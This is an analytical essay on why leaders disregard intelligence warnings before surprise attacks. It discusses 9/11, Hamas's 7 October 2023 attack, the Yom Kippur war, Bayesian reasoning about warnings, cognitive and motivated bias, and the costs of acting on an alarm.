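Studying only the attacks that succeeded creates a different problem. It shows how often a warning came before an attack, but a leader needs to know how often an attack follows a warning, and the two rates can differ widely. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, ten end in an attack. Analysts raised the alarm before eight of those ten, and also in 40 of the 90 crises that passed peacefully. A historian who studies the ten attacks finds that the victims had warning 80 percent of the time and wonders why they didn't act on it. The leaders who lived through all 100 crises heard 48 alarms, and an attack followed only one in six of them.

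Some of those 40 may also have been warnings that worked. War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal, notes in its introduction to an interview with Betts that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones. Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn, in a book on CIA failures, set the agency's successes aside as "nonevents". *Constructing Cassandra*, a review in the CIA's own journal, criticizes them for this and prefers the approach of Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who studied both successes and failures.

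### Dahl's failed and foiled attacks

Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares disasters with cases in which warnings worked. For conventional war, it compares Pearl Harbor with Midway. For terrorism, it compares attacks such as the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and those of 11 September 2001, with plots that the authorities stopped. In a 2011 article, Dahl also analyzed 176 plots against American targets that had failed or been foiled over about 25 years.

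Dahl found that preventing an attack required both precise tactical intelligence about it and a decision-maker willing to listen. Broad strategic warnings, better imagination and cleverer analysis of known facts did little by themselves. Ordinary police work, informers and tips from the public stopped most of the foiled plots. Dahl thus agrees with Levite that Pearl Harbor lacked a specific warning, and with Betts that a specific warning is not enough.

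The five wars mostly support his claim. Meir ordered a large mobilization within hours of Marwan's warning that war would come that day, and Thatcher began assembling a fleet on the evening she learned the date of the invasion. Both had received vaguer warnings for months and responded to them much less. Only Stalin still refused to act after being told that German preparations were complete.

Still, foiled terrorist plots are an easier test than invasions, because police can arrest four men without mobilizing an army. A government would be mistaken to conclude from Dahl's work that it should wait for precise intelligence, which tends to arrive when it is nearly too late to act. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that the idea of an "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

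### Ikani's grades

Ikani grades analysis, communication and reception on separate five-point scales, from full success to complete failure. She applies these scales to three surprises of quite different kinds.

| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian interference in the American election, 2016 | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (European Union) | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |
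| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |

In the American case, the intelligence agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's computers. When an FBI agent telephoned the party to warn it, the switchboard put him through to the help desk, and nine months passed before the party fully cooperated. Only the European case seems to fit Betts's thesis, where the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned their colleagues directly and the colleagues discounted them as hawks on Russia.

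Ikani's scheme also counts reception as a success when leaders take a warning seriously and then dismiss it "on substance", a possibility that Grønning and Stenslie's two types of failure leave out. A warning can also succeed without preventing the event. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a full success because the Biden administration accepted them. The French and German governments heard the same warnings but remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false American intelligence on Iraq's weapons two decades earlier.

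She chose her three cases to illustrate the scheme, so they cannot show how common each kind of failure is. She also assigned the grades herself, after the outcomes were known.

### The August 2001 briefing

The al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, are often cited as a case in which leaders had been warned. The main evidence is an article in the president's daily intelligence briefing of 6 August, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It said the al-Qaeda leader wanted to attack inside the United States, mentioned an old and unconfirmed report that he wanted to hijack an aircraft, and said the FBI had noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings. It gave no date, place or plan, and it added that the FBI was conducting about 70 related investigations, which suggested that the threat was already being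 dealt with.

President George W. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had taken the August 2001 briefing article on Bin Ladin as historical. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an attack inside the United States again before September 11. A Hoover Institution article describes other reports from that summer, including 33 intercepted communications suggesting an imminent attack, but cautions that they should be read alongside the other intelligence that came in.

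American officials did believe that an attack was coming. Most of the reporting pointed to targets overseas, and in June and July 2001 they put embassies on alert and sent warships out of port in the Gulf. Like Kimmel and Short, they expected the attack somewhere else. Ikani blames the administration, whose security policy centered on missile defense, for being unreceptive to warnings about terrorists. This may explain why it gave al-Qaeda a low priority, but not why it took precautions abroad and few at home.

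The specific leads were at lower levels of the agencies. The CIA had known since early 2000 of two al-Qaeda men, one with an American visa, but did not put them on a watch list until late August 2001, when they were already in the country preparing to hijack an airliner. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona suggested checking flight schools for bin Laden's followers, and in August agents in Minnesota arrested an extremist who was taking flying lessons. The strategic warning reached the top, but apparently none of these better clues reached the president, so the failure was partly the leaders' and partly that of the agencies that did not share what they knew.

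### Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 roughly 5,000 fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad broke out of Gaza into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 252, according to *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026). Israel had possessed the attackers' plan for more than a year. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman revealed this in the *New York Times* that November. They described a document of about 40 pages, code-named Jericho Wall by the Israelis, that called for a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing en masse on motorcycles, on foot and by paraglider.

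In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reported that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that matched the plan. A colonel in the division guarding Gaza replied that the scenario was imaginary. The analyst disagreed, and reminded colleagues that Israel had faced something similar on its southern front fifty years before. Gomez (2025) writes in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* that military leaders dismissed such assessments as "fantasies". He adds that in 2021 the army had judged the chance of an invasion negligible, partly because of the border barrier, and shifted its intelligence focus from Hamas's men to the group's rockets.

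The army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published their own inquiries in early 2025. The army found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and had prepared for a limited raid at most. The Shin Bet acknowledged that it had seen versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but treated neither as a real threat. It also blamed the government's policy of buying quiet, which let Qatari money reach Gaza. On the night before the attack, both services noticed unusual signs, including Israeli SIM cards being activated in Gaza. Senior officers conferred by telephone but did not raise a general alarm.

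### What reached ministers in 2023

Whether ministers ignored a warning depends on which warning is meant. Gomez writes that "Israeli leadership" had the battle plan, but this could mean generals. Bergman and Goldman found it unclear whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu or other ministers had seen the plan, and there is no public evidence that the July analysis went to them.

Netanyahu did receive more general warnings. The army confirmed in 2024 that military intelligence had sent him four letters between March and July 2023 about how Israel's enemies viewed its internal crisis over judicial reform. His office replied that none warned of an attack from Gaza and that they said the opposite about Hamas's intentions. Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff and now his main rival, accuses him of ignoring warnings from the security services and the United Arab Emirates. Netanyahu denies it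 and says the services did not wake him that night, according to AFP.

The army's inquiries cannot settle this, because they did not examine decisions by political leaders. In 1973 the government appointed the Agranat Commission within weeks of the war. After the October 7 attack, ministers and the opposition have argued for three years over who should choose the members of an inquiry (Yonatan, 2026, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*). In July 2026 Netanyahu's coalition passed the first reading of a bill for a six-member political committee (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

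After the October election, the new parliament voted 65 to 50 on 25 November to advance a rival bill for an independent state commission. The commission would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war onward and have to report within a year of its creation, according to Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*. It would also investigate Netanyahu's role before the attack, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026). The bill needs three more readings, and no commission exists yet. On 4 December Netanyahu dropped his opposition to a state commission, on condition of a unity government and a judge acceptable to both sides, The Times of Israel reported in *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry*.

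The public evidence suggests that 7 October was more like 1973 than like the surprises Betts's thesis describes. People inside the army did not believe the plan or the analyst's warning, and ministers received the official view that Hamas did not want a war. A commission with access to cabinet papers could reach a different conclusion.

### What remains of the thesis

A weaker claim than Betts's holds up. Before most of these surprises, somebody in the victim's government understood the danger fairly well, and leaders had enough general notice to justify some precautions. But leaders rarely received a clear official estimate that an attack was coming and rejected it. More often, analysts and leaders shared an assumption that made the danger look small.

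Leaders had often helped to create that assumption. Stalin's analysts wrote what he already thought, and Dayan argued for his own version of the conception in July 1973. *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, similarly argues that the political leadership's part in the failures of 1973 and 2023 went beyond formal responsibility. This agrees with Betts's 1978 argument that analysis and decision cannot be cleanly separated, but it weakens his later emphasis on disbelief.

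Leaders are also responsible for how heavily they rely on the estimate being right. In 1973 the Israeli army counted on having time to call up its reserves, and in 2023 it thought a barrier and a small garrison were enough for Gaza. Better intelligence might have exposed either mistake, but a government could have corrected both without expecting war.

Nobody knows how many surprises fit each description. The cases here are famous disasters, and nobody has drawn a fair sample of crises that includes the warnings leaders heeded and the warnings of events that never happened.

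## Why do leaders disbelieve warnings?

A leader can reason well and still disbelieve a warning that later proves true. How far a report should change someone's mind depends partly on the prior, which is how probable the event seemed before the report arrived. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the report is when an attack is coming than when none is.

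Suppose a warning is five times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not. An official who puts the chance of attack at 2 percent starts with odds of 2 to 98, which the warning raises to 10 to 98, or about 9 percent. A colleague who puts it at 0.1 percent starts with odds of 1 to 999, which rise to 5 to 999, or about 0.5 percent. Both have read the same report, agree about its quality and have done the arithmetic correctly, but the colleague still thinks an attack very unlikely because of a lower starting estimate.

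More warnings would slowly bring their estimates closer together. After three independent warnings of the same quality, the official who started at 2 percent would be at about 72 percent and the colleague at about 11. If all three came from one rumor, they would count as one. The same applies to reassurances. In July 1990, several people passed assurances about Iraq to Washington, but these mostly came from Saddam.

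A leader can also reason well from false information. Janice Gross Stein's *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), which compares the Israeli surprises of 1973 and 2023, notes that Meir learned about the secret listening devices in Egypt on a 1972 visit to the unit that ran them. Meir later testified that the devices made her confident that war was unlikely to start without a warning. Dayan twice asked Zeira whether the Egyptian lines had produced anything, and Zeira answered that they were "absolutely quiet". If working devices would have caught signs of war nine times in ten, their silence should have lowered an estimated 20 percent chance of war to about 2 percent. But the devices were off, so their silence was not evidence against war.

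### Reading evidence through expectations

Disbelief becomes an error when a leader counts his expectations twice, first in his initial estimate of the chance of attack and again as a reason to dismiss each new report. If he starts at 2 percent and receives five independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not, his estimate should rise to about 40 percent. If he instead explains each report away as it arrives, he will still be at 2 percent after the fifth, and will probably feel that he has examined all the evidence.

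Leaders may disbelieve a warning because it contradicts what they already believe. This is a cognitive bias, an error that comes from how people process information, regardless of what they wish to be true. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of it in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He thought people always interpret facts through their beliefs, and wrote, in a passage Stein quotes, "There is no such thing as 'letting the facts speak for themselves'". Scientists also keep a good theory when one experiment contradicts it, and a statesman who changed his mind with every cable would be useless. But Jervis thought people often hold on to their beliefs for too long, without noticing that their confidence comes more from those beliefs than from the evidence.

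Robert Jervis studied why the CIA failed to foresee the 1979 Iranian revolution. Analysts believed the Shah would crack down hard if the protests became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not serious. They could not have discovered their mistake until it was too late to matter.

Israeli officers drew similar conclusions in 2023. According to Stein, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited Hamas attack was so likely around Yom Kippur, on 24 and 25 September, that they recommended striking first. The army refused but sent more infantry to the Gaza border. When no attack came, commanders grew more confident that Hamas was afraid of them. But Hamas would also have stayed quiet if it had postponed its attack, so the quiet was weak evidence for either view.

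On the night of 6 October an intelligence officer reported that a known Hamas commander seemed to be preparing a raid, and his superiors called it routine training. A few hours later they discounted the newly active Israeli SIM cards as "a weak signal", because Hamas had activated cards before without attacking. Each judgment was defensible on its own, but an important collection system in Unit 8200 was down from eleven that night until five. The unit's commander says he reported the fault, but for unknown reasons the report did not get through. Senior officers may therefore have been reassured by the absence of other signs, as Meir had been fifty years earlier.

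### Wanting a warning to be wrong

Motivated bias comes from wanting or needing a conclusion to be true. In *Between Peace and War* (1981), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied leaders who had provoked international crises. He found that those who felt forced to act by domestic politics or a weakening strategic position tended to persuade themselves that the other side would back down, and to ignore signs that it would fight. Lebow and Stein developed the idea with Jervis in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). Much of their evidence concerns governments that issue challenges, but they thought defenders could deceive themselves in the same way. Lebow argued that British ministers before the Falklands war had a motive to believe Argentina would not invade, because the alternatives were to give up the islands or pay to defend them.

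Lebow drew on *Decision Making* (1977), in which the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described what they called defensive avoidance. It begins when a person sees serious risks in every available course and has lost hope of finding a better one. Janis and Mann thought such a person usually escapes the distress by putting off the decision, leaving it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of the least bad course and avoiding information against it. Carrington's postponement of the Falklands paper in March 1982 fits the pattern, though he also had an ordinary reason to wait for Argentina's reply. Stalin's belief that an ultimatum was coming also fits, because it let him avoid choosing between mobilizing and doing nothing.

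Stein argues that cognitive bias can explain why people protect a belief but does not predict which belief they will protect, and that motives fill this gap. In her view, Benjamin Netanyahu's government, which took office in December 2022, depended on two far-right parties whose priority was Israeli settlement of the West Bank. A quiet Hamas in Gaza let the government concentrate on settlement and weakened the rival Palestinian Authority. Ministers therefore had no incentive to question the estimate that Hamas was deterred or the army's confidence in its border fence.

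Israeli leaders were less trusting when an estimate was inconvenient. In March 2023, military intelligence sent Netanyahu the first of its letters about judicial reform, warning that the conflict over it was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to attack, perhaps at the same time. In July the head of the Shin Bet told him that war was coming. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and, according to Stein, regarded them as interference in politics. He also made it known that he expected detailed information to support any future warning of war.

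### Telling the two apart

The two kinds of bias can produce the same mistake, so the mistake alone is not evidence for either. The table lists what an investigator should expect to find in each case.

| What to look at | If expectations caused the error | If a motive caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Who was wrong | Anyone with the same starting beliefs, whatever they had to lose | Mostly people whose policy or career depended on the belief |
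| Unexpected good news | They doubted it as much as unexpected bad news | They accepted it quickly |
| Acting became cheaper, with no new intelligence | They went on thinking the danger small | They began to take the danger seriously |
| A chance to learn more | They took it, though they may have looked in the wrong place | They avoided it |

By these tests the American error of November 1950 looks mainly cognitive, because analysts in Washington, who had no offensive to protect, were as wrong about China as MacArthur was. Zeira's refusal to use the listening devices looks like avoidance, but he had another reason. Stein records that Egypt had found one some months before the war and that Israel had restricted their use.

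Stein's explanation of why Israeli ministers believed in 2023 that Hamas was deterred does not easily account for the many other people who believed it too. A Hoover Institution policy brief traces the failure to flawed ideas shared by elected and unelected officials, some of which had guided Israeli policy for more than a decade, since well before the governing coalition took office. *Early Warning Revisited*, a study published by the Israeli army, finds that the intelligence services and the army's high command both failed to notice that their ideas about deterring Hamas were out of date. The generals had no settlement program to defend, but they may have had other motives for believing that Hamas was deterred, such as protecting their reputation and justifying an expensive fence.

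Motive better explains Netanyahu's reaction to the warnings about judicial reform. He accepted the intelligence services' reports on Hamas when they suited his policy and rejected their warnings of war when they did not. He could defend this by saying that he suspected the services of having a political agenda, which would be a reason to give their reports less weight. But he would have to show that he also doubted the reports he welcomed. Stein admits that the evidence is not definitive.

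Rose McDermott, a political scientist who has studied intelligence failures with Uri Bar-Joseph, doubts that the mind really separates wishes from habits of thought. She accepts that the distinction was useful for analysis but says the two constantly influence each other. A leader may adopt a policy because he expects no attack, and then need to keep expecting none because he has adopted the policy. An investigator can still ask what would have changed his mind. Better intelligence might have been enough for Truman's advisers in 1950, but a leader protecting his policy may need an easier way to abandon it.

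### The personality of the person in charge

Some researchers think that individuals differ so much in their openness to evidence that general biases explain too little. Bar-Joseph and the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued in 2003 that Zeira and Yona Bandman, his chief analyst on Egypt, had an unusually high need for closure, a desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on an early answer and then hold on to it. Zeira believed that an intelligence chief should give the army a clear-cut estimate and accept the risk of a clear-cut mistake.

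The need for closure is a desire for a firm conclusion, whatever that conclusion may be. It can explain why Zeira held on to his estimate, but not why he estimated that war was unlikely. He might have held on to a belief that war was certain in the same way, and he would then probably be remembered as the officer who foresaw it.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott took the idea further in *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), adding narcissism, which makes people resent criticism and distrust others. They paired each of three surprises with a later test in the same war:

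- Stalin rejected the warnings of June 1941, but that autumn he accepted intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia and moved troops from there to defend Moscow.
- North Korea surprised the Americans in June 1950, and the Chinese surprised MacArthur that autumn.
- Israel missed the attack of 6 October 1973, but six days later the Mossad learned that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. Meir's inner cabinet believed the report, dropped its plans for a ceasefire and prepared to meet the attack.

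Bar-Joseph and McDermott argue that Stalin and the Israelis learned from their first failure and that MacArthur's personality stopped him from learning. To support the emphasis on individuals, Bar-Joseph points to pairs of men who saw much the same evidence at the same time and disagreed, such as Stalin and Zhukov in 1941, or Zeira and the signals intelligence officer Yoel Ben-Porat in 1973.

The reviewers in *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) admired the book but questioned its comparisons. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that believing no attack is coming is different from believing one is. He also saw little reason to blame MacArthur for the surprise of June 1950, and if MacArthur was not to blame, he had no mistake of his own to learn from. The comparisons also share a problem with Levite's use of Midway, because warnings are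 easier to believe once a war has begun. To Erik Dahl, the evidence that Stalin had learned seemed to be mainly that he listened the second time.

Joshua Rovner, of American University, asked what evidence could prove the theory wrong. The book attributes Stalin's distrust of British warnings to paranoia, but he was not paranoid about Hitler. It explains that exception separately, suggesting that childhood abuse had led him to identify with aggressors. It then explains his open-mindedness before the battle of Moscow by a new fear of being wrong. Rovner observed that if Stalin had made a second mistake, the book could have blamed his narcissism for that as well.

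Most diagnoses of a leader's character made after a disaster are open to hindsight bias, because stubbornness is remembered as resolve when the leader turns out to be right. Charles Allen dismissed the Egyptian and Syrian build-up in 1973 and was right about Iraq in 1990, presumably with much the same personality. Two people can also disagree about the same evidence because they have different priors, without either having a character flaw. Rovner offers a simpler explanation for three of the failures, which he calls victory fever, the overconfidence that follows success. Stalin had secured his pact with Hitler, MacArthur had won at Inchon, and Zeira had correctly judged in May 1973 that war was not coming.

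Researchers could test the theory by giving officials a personality questionnaire before a crisis and then scoring the accuracy of their estimates. Bar-Joseph and McDermott recommend screening intelligence officers by personality, which would be easier to justify after such a test.

### What researchers have measured

The best measurements of how well officials judge uncertainty come from Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, though the study tests what officials know and predict, not how they respond to warnings. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of them students at senior military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

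Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each person by the squared difference between estimate and truth, so a perfect score is 0 and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. The average was 0.28. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time, and 96 percent would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

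A leader who starts out too confident that no attack is coming will be less alarmed by each warning than he should be. Suppose he puts the chance of attack at 10 percent and receives a warning that is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. He should raise his estimate to about 36 percent. If his initial evidence justified an estimate of 32 percent, the same warning should raise it to about 70 percent. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because Friedman's statements were not forecasts of invasion.

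Friedman also found that officials too readily believed whatever statement he gave them. Half of them might estimate the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. The effect of this bias on warnings depends on the question. Officials asked whether an enemy will attack may overrate the danger. Israeli officials in 2023 were discussing whether Hamas was deterred, and the same bias would have made them too ready to say yes.

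Some randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before they answered the questionnaire. They scored an average of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they were more cautious. That is a useful gain for two minutes of reading, although Friedman did not test whether it lasts. He advises treating an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40 percent likely than 10. This works for his questionnaire, but a government that applied it to every hostile neighbor could never demobilize.

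Friedman's survey of officers measured quick individual judgments, and studies of finished intelligence work disagree about overconfidence. According to Friedman's summary, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found a mixture in 99 American forecasts. The analysts may have been better judges than Friedman's officers, or review by colleagues may correct much of the overconfidence. Leaders often judge quickly and alone, without such review.

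Experiments on politicians and policymakers point to motivated bias. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures comparing public and private services. The politicians misread the figures more often when the correct answer conflicted with their views on privatization, and additional evidence increased the influence of those views. In experiments at development bank workshops, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers changed their estimates of a program's effect more after good news than after bad. None of these people faced an enemy or a deadline, and a leader who fears war might weigh bad news more heavily. Still, the Danish result suggests that more evidence may not persuade a leader who resists an unwelcome warning.

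### Israel's devil's advocates

In 1974, after the inquiry into the Yom Kippur surprise attack, Israeli Military Intelligence created a department to contradict the agency's own assessments, according to the magazine Al Majalla. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

In September 2023 the department worked as its founders had intended. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays an Israeli television report, says that in the weeks before the attack the unit's head made four challenges to the view that Hamas wanted quiet. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at Military Intelligence's annual assessment on the 26th, and argued his case to the head of the branch the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving toward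 normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. By his account, the papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. The account comes from a letter he wrote that December, when he had an interest in showing that he had done his job, but he gave dates that an inquiry could check.

His argument was good but had no apparent effect, perhaps partly because of what he predicted. A "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which the army already thought Hamas was capable of, and he apparently offered an interpretation of known events without new evidence of an invasion. He also made three of his four attempts just after the Yom Kippur alert passed without an attack.

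Bayes' rule also shows a weakness in the idea of an official dissenter. If the department writes a contrary paper in eight out of ten quiet years and in eight out of ten years that end in war, the paper is no evidence of war, however well its author argues. If it wrote one in only two out of ten quiet years, the paper would multiply the odds of war by four. An office whose job is to disagree therefore loses credibility by disagreeing so often, and readers can politely note its dissent and carry on. Stein thinks that devil's advocates have failed "again and again" because consensus, hierarchy and routine weaken them over time.

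A dissenter could also seek new information, which is more useful than arguing. If the department had been able to order collection, it might have asked for information on what Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders intended, which Military Intelligence had largely stopped gathering months before the attack. This would have produced new facts that readers could not discount as the department's usual contrariness, but it would not have helped with a prime minister who did not want to hear them.

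One failure is a poor basis for judging the department's fifty years of work. Its critics would need to know how often its objections changed an estimate, and how often the change improved it.

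## When is it reasonable not to act on a warning?

A leader can believe a warning and still have good reasons to do nothing. Calling up an army takes people away from their work, may alarm the enemy into attacking, and achieves nothing if no attack was coming. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Kent Center, Davis (2003) judged from the public record that before September 11, 2001, American officials had received and believed strategic warning about al-Qaeda but did not take protective measures to match. He notes that some observers call this "inconvenient warning", because officials accepted that the threat was real but were unwilling to bear the political and economic burdens of meeting it. Disbelief, which Betts treats as the main cause of surprise, does not explain such a case.

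### The action threshold

Suppose an attack would cause a loss L, and a response costs C and prevents a share e of that loss. If the chance of attack is p, a leader who does nothing expects to lose pL, while one who responds expects to lose C + p(1 − e)L. Responding is therefore better when p is greater than C/(eL), which is called the action threshold.

If a response costs 1 and would prevent half of the 40 in damage from an attack, the threshold for acting is an attack probability of 1/(0.5 × 40), or 5 percent. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one official put the probability at 9 percent and his colleague put it at about 0.5 percent after the same report. With these costs, only the first should act.

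The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. For a country that an attack could destroy, L might be 400, and the threshold would be 0.5 percent. The probability and the cost have to cover the same period, so this doesn't mean such a country should stay mobilized forever. A 2 percent chance of attack in a year is only about 0.04 percent in an average week, while each week of mobilization costs roughly as much as the last.

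The threshold for acting also rises as time runs out. If a response that would have prevented half the damage a month ago can now prevent only a tenth, the threshold rises from 5 to 25 percent. Waiting for better evidence is therefore reasonable only if it is likely to arrive before the useful options disappear. Zeira's unfounded promise of ample notice encouraged the Israeli army to wait in 1973.

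### What acting costs

The most obvious drawbacks of acting on a warning are expense and disruption. Davis reports that policy officials complained that regular warning reports took too little account of the "wrenching shift" in resources that acting on them would require. Money spent on one threat also can't be spent on others. Nott's refusal to keep Endurance in the South Atlantic was a choice of this kind, whether or not it was the right one.

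Acting may also provoke the adversary. Stalin feared this in 1941, and Carrington advised against sending a large fleet for the same reason three days before the Argentine landing. The formula can include this risk. If mobilizing would raise the chance of attack by five percentage points, the extra expected loss in the example is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1, which doubles the cost of responding and raises the threshold from 5 to 10 percent.

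Mobilization can deter as well as provoke. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs, because the government has spent the money whatever happens next, and tie its hands, because backing down becomes less attractive. A government that mobilizes may look more determined for both reasons, but it also has less room to compromise if the warning turns out to be wrong.

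Acting on a warning can mean breaking with allies or with a declared policy. Dayan worried in 1973 that full mobilization would make Israel look like the aggressor, and Washington in 1990 did not want to offend Arab governments that were trying to settle Iraq's quarrel with Kuwait themselves. Copple cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who found that American leaders largely failed to recognize clear warnings of the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because they were pursuing policies that sometimes conflicted with those warnings. For China's entry into Korea, "clear" is too strong, since the official estimates described it as improbable.

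A response can also expose the source of the warning. Churchill disguised the origin of his message to Stalin to protect British codebreaking, which made the message easier to dismiss. Broadcasting Egypt's plan on the morning of 6 October 1973 might have stopped the war, but it could have led to Marwan's death. An intelligence service worries more about this risk than a prime minister does, and may hold back information that would have justified acting.

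### Blame

The costs described so far fall on the country or its intelligence services, but the leader takes the blame for a false alarm, which alone can change the decision. If that blame raises the cost of responding from 1 to 4, the threshold for acting rises from 5 to 20 percent, and a leader who believes an attack is 9 percent likely does nothing. An observer who sees only the inaction might easily conclude that the leader disbelieved the warning.

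Strictly, he incurs the extra 3 only if no attack comes, which makes the threshold about 17 percent. Blaming leaders equally for being caught unprepared lowers it only to about 15 percent. To restore the original 5 percent, the blame for being caught would have to be 19 times as heavy as the blame for a false alarm, because at a 5 percent chance of attack, a leader who responds will face an average of 19 false alarms for every real attack.

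A former American intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief thinks that in practice policymakers have more incentive not to act on a warning. A policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for failing to act on a correct one is spread across predecessors, colleagues and institutions. The Falklands case fits this view, since the official inquiry blamed nobody, but 1973 fits it less well because Elazar and Zeira lost their posts over the surprise.

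His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American intelligence predicted the invasion, but Western governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and greatly increased arms deliveries only after it began. The corporate intelligence team he led gave a similar warning, and his company moved its people in time. But the company's decision was much easier, because it could bring its employees back if nothing happened. Early sanctions would have caused governments problems at home and used up a threat that might have deterred Russia. The governments' slowness may have been a mistake, but the comparison doesn't show that they were less willing than the company to act on the same evidence.

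### False alarms

Davis lists officials' memory of past false alarms among the reasons they reject new warnings. Some loss of trust is rational. Suppose an analyst sounds an alert before half of all attacks and in one quiet year out of ten. His alert is five times as likely before an attack as in a quiet year, so it raises a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 2 percent to about 9 percent. If the leader decides that the analyst sounds alerts in one quiet year out of four, an alert is only twice as likely before an attack, and it raises his estimate to about 4 percent. A leader who acts when the chance of attack reaches 5 percent would act on the alert in the first case but not in the second.

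A single false alarm shouldn't settle whether a leader has the better or the worse analyst. The worse one is 2.5 times as likely to raise a false alarm in a quiet year, so a false alarm does count against the analyst. But the better analyst stays silent in 90 percent of quiet years and the worse one in 75 percent, so each quiet year without a warning counts slightly in the analyst's favor, and about five of them make up for one false alarm. A leader who remembers only the false alarms will trust the analyst too little.

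People who warn too often lose credibility. The Diplomat's *Left on Read* (2024) argues that "overwarning" about a Chinese attack on Taiwan threatens Washington's ability to convince the Taiwanese when the danger is real. But an analyst also fails at his job if he protects his reputation by withholding a warning that justifies modest precautions.

A successful response can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose that ten out of 100 alerts concern attacks the enemy intends, and that the victim's precautions persuade him to call off eight. The leader sees two attacks in 100 alerts and concludes that an alert means a 2 percent chance of war, which is below his threshold for responding. He stops responding, and ten attacks follow the next 100 alerts. To avoid this mistake, he must find out what the enemy had intended, not only whether an attack came. That can be very hard. Historians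 still disagree, for example, about whether Sadat was bluffing when Israel went on alert in spring 1973.

### Do voters punish preparation?

Elected leaders might reasonably fear that voters will not reward them for taking precautions. The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparedness.

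Healy and Malhotra combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in nearly all American counties. They controlled for each county's fixed characteristics, national swings in each election and the county's previous vote, so the estimates rest mainly on changes in spending within counties. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They found no significant effect of preparedness spending, and the estimates were close to zero. When they separated the types of relief, they found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals, not collective help such as clearing debris.

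They also found that damage was lower where the government had spent more on preparedness over the previous two election cycles, and estimated that a dollar prevented more than $7 of damage in the next cycle and about $15 in all. The margin of error on the first figure is wide, from under $2 to about $13, and later projects would probably prevent less damage per dollar than the most urgent ones. Even so, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

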